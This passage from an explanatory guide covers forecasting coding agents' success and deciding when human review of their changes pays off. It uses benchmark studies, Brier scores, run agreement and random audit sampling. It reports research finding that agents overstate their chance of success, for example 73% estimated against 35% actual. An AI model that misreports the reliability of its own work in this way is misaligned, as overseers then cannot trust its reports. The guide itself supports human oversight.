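If r is 0.75, a new test task costs $30 to prepare and a run costs $2, about two runs of each task is best. If the tasks come from the team's ordinary work and cost nothing extra, one run of each is best. The team should add runs when it wants to know about a particular task, such as the nightly reconciliation, or to measure consistency.

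### Features of the new task

Some tasks are visibly harder than others, and a forecast that uses this information can beat the agent's average rate. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and predicts

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

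An agent has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. An agent with a 58% chance on one task has a 34% chance on a task one unit harder.

To estimate the difficulty of tasks that no agent had attempted, the researchers had a language model rate each task on criteria such as how much specialist knowledge it required. They then fitted a regression to convert the ratings into a difficulty estimate. They measured the forecasts by AUC, the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

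| Benchmark | Agent's average rate | Ratings from the task description | Ratings that also used the code, tests and solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GSO (making software faster) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Task-level forecasts beat the average rate on all four benchmarks when the model could see all the task information, including the solution. But nobody has the solution before delegating a task. When the model saw only the description, the advantage was smaller on three benchmarks and absent on GSO. The average rate has an AUC above 0.5 here because the pairs include both strong and weak agents. For a team with one agent, the average rate gives every task the same forecast, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

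The team's own code is also unlike any benchmark. When Ge and colleagues trained their method on three benchmarks and tested it on SWE-bench Pro, its AUC was at most 0.70. Forecasts based on the model's average success rate scored 0.57, and a version of the method given all the results scored 0.91. They call such forecasts a coarse first estimate.

An engineer could also estimate some predictors of success in advance. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 coding tasks that one agent had attempted several times each. The agent always succeeded on 49.8% of them, always failed on 32.5% and had mixed results on the rest. Their forecasts reached an AUC of 0.86, mainly by using repository size and how scattered the changes in the reference solution were. The agent doesn't have that solution, but an engineer can often guess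 whether the discount rule needs one edit or twelve in different files.

Simple counts are much weaker predictors. Srinivasan and colleagues got an AUC of about 0.57 using the length of the description, the number of code blocks and similar features, and 0.97 using the agent's success rate in other runs of the same task. For a recurring job, the record of that job is therefore a far better guide than its description, but the discount rule has no such record.

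Watching the start of a run doesn't seem to help much either. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to tell successful from failed runs of the same task after the first 20,000 tokens. By then, in their main data set, 88% of the runs had tried a test and a third had edited code. Simple models and a small language model they had trained for the purpose all had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance.

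Restarting the runs with the lowest forecasts also did worse than letting them finish. With a combined limit of 75,000 tokens for both attempts, one agent solved 46.2% of tasks without restarts and 41.5% with them. An awkward start alone is a poor reason to restart a run, though an experienced engineer might notice signs that these predictors missed.

### What the agent's confidence adds

Agents usually overestimate their chance of success when asked, though asking takes little effort. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent using the same model estimated the chance of success either before the run, after seeing the finished patch, or after seeing the patch and being told to look for bugs.

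| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate for the finished patch | AUC before the run | AUC for the finished patch | AUC when looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the patch did not improve the estimates, perhaps because a plausible patch made the agent less critical. With only 100 tasks, though, most of these AUC values are not clearly different from one another or from guessing.

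Agents' confidence in the middle of a run is no better a predictor of success. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Average confidence was still 65% at the end. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell during most GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 runs, but it fell by similar amounts in successes and failures.

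A team can correct overconfidence by comparing past estimates with outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex and reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 points to 1. But this correction can't help the agent tell good patches from bad ones. If the agent gives both about the same estimate, the corrected estimates will all be close to its 35% success rate, which the team already knew.

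Rabanser and colleagues found the same difference. In recent models, stated confidence matched average success noticeably better than in earlier ones. Confidence also generally became better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The team should therefore let confidence change its forecast only if high-confidence runs in its own log have succeeded more often than low-confidence ones.

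### Agreement among runs

Whether several runs give the same result is also evidence. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several articles. The table compares accuracy for a single run with accuracy when three runs agreed. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how much agreement multiplied the odds of a correct answer.

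| Model | Accuracy of one run | Questions on which three runs agreed | Accuracy when they agreed | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | × 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% | × 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% | × 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | × 1.1 |

For three of the models, agreement was useful evidence. It also identified wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.74 compared with 0.48 to 0.55. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that call tools. When repeated runs used the same tools in much the same order, 90.2% of results were correct, compared with 61.2% when the runs differed widely.

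Part of this pattern comes from difficulty, because an agent's runs tend to agree and be right on easy questions. Among the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no more accurate when its runs followed similar steps. If the team has already lowered its forecast because a task looks hard, disagreement between runs should lower it by less than the overall figures suggest.

Agreement is also weak evidence when runs make the same mistake. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent. If three runs agree, they are right 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93% of the time. Now suppose that a misunderstanding makes every run wrong on a tenth of the questions, and that the agent is right about 78% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 70%, but three runs that agree are now right only 79% of the time. Runs might all make the same wrong assumption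 about the discount rule if the instructions don't specify whether the discount applies before or after tax.

Mehta found that on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the model behaved consistently but its answer was marked wrong. A majority vote of three runs therefore raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently from the answer key.

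Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kaddour and colleagues found that their three models were overconfident about the same tasks. In forecasts made before the run, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

If the team's own records show that agreement doubles the odds of success, the team can update its forecast for the discount rule. A 58% chance is odds of 0.58/0.42, or 1.38. Doubling the odds gives 2.76, which is a 73% chance. Two correct patches rarely have identical code, so the team would need to compare what they do, for example by calculating the same 50 invoices with each. Mehta's evidence is about short answers, and agreement between patches may be stronger or weaker evidence of success.

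### Scoring the forecasts

The team can find out whether these adjustments help by writing down a forecast before each task and scoring it afterward. The Brier score is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, although Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the agent succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

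Always forecasting the true base rate p gives an average score of p(1 − p). At a 70% success rate, this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and an adjustment is worth using only if it scores lower. Always forecasting 50%, which requires no information, scores 0.25. Always forecasting 73% for an agent that succeeds 35% of the time, as GPT-5.2-Codex did, scores 0.37, much worse than the 50% forecast.

Suppose an engineer sorts the team's 200 tasks by difficulty before seeing any results. The agent succeeds on 102 of the 120 easier tasks (85%) and 38 of the 80 harder ones (47.5%). Forecasts of 85% and 47.5% would have scored

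0.6 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.475 × 0.525 ≈ 0.176,

a 16% improvement on 0.21. The score falls because the forecasts differ between tasks and are right on average within each group. A base-rate forecast is also right on average, but it gives no help in choosing which tasks to review.

For a fair test, the team should use later tasks than those that supplied the rates. Even if the two groups really have these success rates, the team would need about 190 new tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the engineer's sorting beats the base rate. If the team scores several forecasts for one task, it should count them as one piece of evidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) does this for its live tests by resampling whole tasks when it calculates margins of error.

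The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for ignoring rare failures, even though those failures could be the main reason to review the work. If an agent fails 1% of the time, a forecaster who always gives a 99% chance of success scores 0.0099, and one who always gives 100% scores 0.0100.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself if the losses it prevents are larger, on average, than its cost:

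failure chance × loss × chance that the review finds the error > cost of the review.

The failure chance here is the inherent risk, before anyone checks the work. The loss is the extra cost of finding the error later, such as refunds and corrected invoices. It excludes the cost of fixing the code, which the team would pay either way.

For the discount rule, the failure chance is 42%. Suppose an error would cost $500, an engineer would find it 70% of the time and the review costs $60. The review is then worth

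0.42 × $500 × 0.70 = $147,

or $87 more than it costs. The break-even failure chance is the cost divided by the loss and the chance of finding the error: 60/(500 × 0.70), or about 17%.

The 42% needs care because the team's log counts a run as a failure only when it fails the tests, and the team learns about those failures without paying for a review. Once the discount rule has passed the tests, the relevant figure is the chance that it is still wrong. In the earlier regrading example, an engineer found problems in 8 of 40 (20%) changes that had passed. At that rate, a review is worth $70, only $10 more than it costs.

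The engineer can also skim the change instead of reading every line. Suppose skimming costs $15 and finds 30% of errors. The table shows the average gain from each kind of review, minus its cost.

| Failure chance | Skimming | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | $48 | $87 |
| 20% | $15 | $10 |
| 10% | $0 | −$25 |

A full review is better when the chance of failure is above 22.5%. If the billing tests are as good as the team's other tests, skimming is slightly better for a change that has passed. If the billing tests rarely check rounding or tax, the chance of a hidden error is probably above 22.5%, and the engineer should read every line.

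The team can check the assumed 70% detection rate by having a second engineer independently read a sample of changes before anyone corrects them. If she finds ten errors and the first reviewer found seven of them, the first reviewer's detection rate is about 70%. The estimate will be too high if both tend to miss the same subtle mistakes.

### Rare failures with large losses

If a failure would cost $500, 30 successes in 30 comparable tasks would be enough to justify skipping the full review. The highest failure rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is 9.5%, and even at that rate the review would be worth only $33.

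The same record is far too short if an error would cost $50,000, as it might if the agent sent incorrect refunds to thousands of customers. The break-even failure chance is then 0.17%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent fails less often than this, the team would need about 1,750 successes and no failures. The team should not enter a failure chance of zero just because it has never seen a failure. One correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The estimated failure chance is then 1/32, or about 3%, which makes the review worth more than $1,000.

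The team could not realistically collect a log that would justify skipping this review, so reducing the possible loss is more practical. If the team first applies the change to 1% of customers and can stop it there, the loss might fall from $50,000 to $500, which brings the break-even point back to 17%.

The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $500. This is reasonable for a company that can absorb the larger loss. If one failure could bankrupt the company or injure someone, the team should require a review or not give the agent the task, regardless of the average loss.

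### When the interval includes the break-even point

Sometimes the log can't show whether a task's failure rate is above or below the break-even rate. Suppose the agent has failed on 5 of 50 documentation changes, and the costs are the same as for the discount rule. The observed failure rate is 10%, but the Wilson interval, 4% to 21%, includes the break-even rate of 17%.

For a single change, the team can use its best estimate of the failure chance. A review's value is proportional to that chance, so the possibilities above and below the estimate balance out. At 10%, a full review is worth $35 and costs $60, so skipping it saves $25 on average. If the true rate is 21%, skipping it loses about $15. Mistakes near the break-even point lose little money because the review is worth about as much as it costs.

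The uncertainty matters more when the team sets a policy for hundreds of changes. A loss of $15 on each of 300 changes would total $4,500, and the team might never notice if nobody checked the work. It then makes sense to do some reviews that cost more than they save on those changes, because their results also improve later decisions.

### Reviews that keep the log up to date

If the team stops reviewing documentation changes, it also stops recording most of the errors in them. The logged success rate then stays at 90% even if a new version of the agent does much worse. Giving old results less weight doesn't solve this, because there are no new results to replace them.

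Reviewing a random sample of changes keeps the record current. If each review has a net cost of $25, reviewing one documentation change in ten adds an average of $2.50 per change. The team then has to allow for the sampling when it calculates the agent's failure rate. Suppose that in one quarter the agent makes 50 risky changes and 150 routine ones. Engineers review all the risky changes and find errors in 20, and they review 15 randomly chosen routine changes and find errors in 2.

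Dividing the 22 errors found by the 65 reviewed changes gives a failure rate of 34%, which is too high because most of the reviewed changes were risky. Each routine change in the sample represents ten, so the two errors found in routine changes represent about 20. Adding the 20 errors found in risky changes gives an estimate of 40 errors in all 200 changes, or 20%. If reviewers find only 70% of errors, the true rate is nearer 29%.

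Fifteen reviews are still too few to estimate the error rate on routine work precisely. The Wilson interval for 2 errors in 15 reviews is 4% to 38%, so the team should combine several quarters if the agent hasn't changed much, or review a larger share after an upgrade. It should also choose the sample at random before anyone looks at the changes. If engineers choose which changes to check, they will probably pick suspicious ones, and multiplying those errors by ten would make the agent look much worse than it is.
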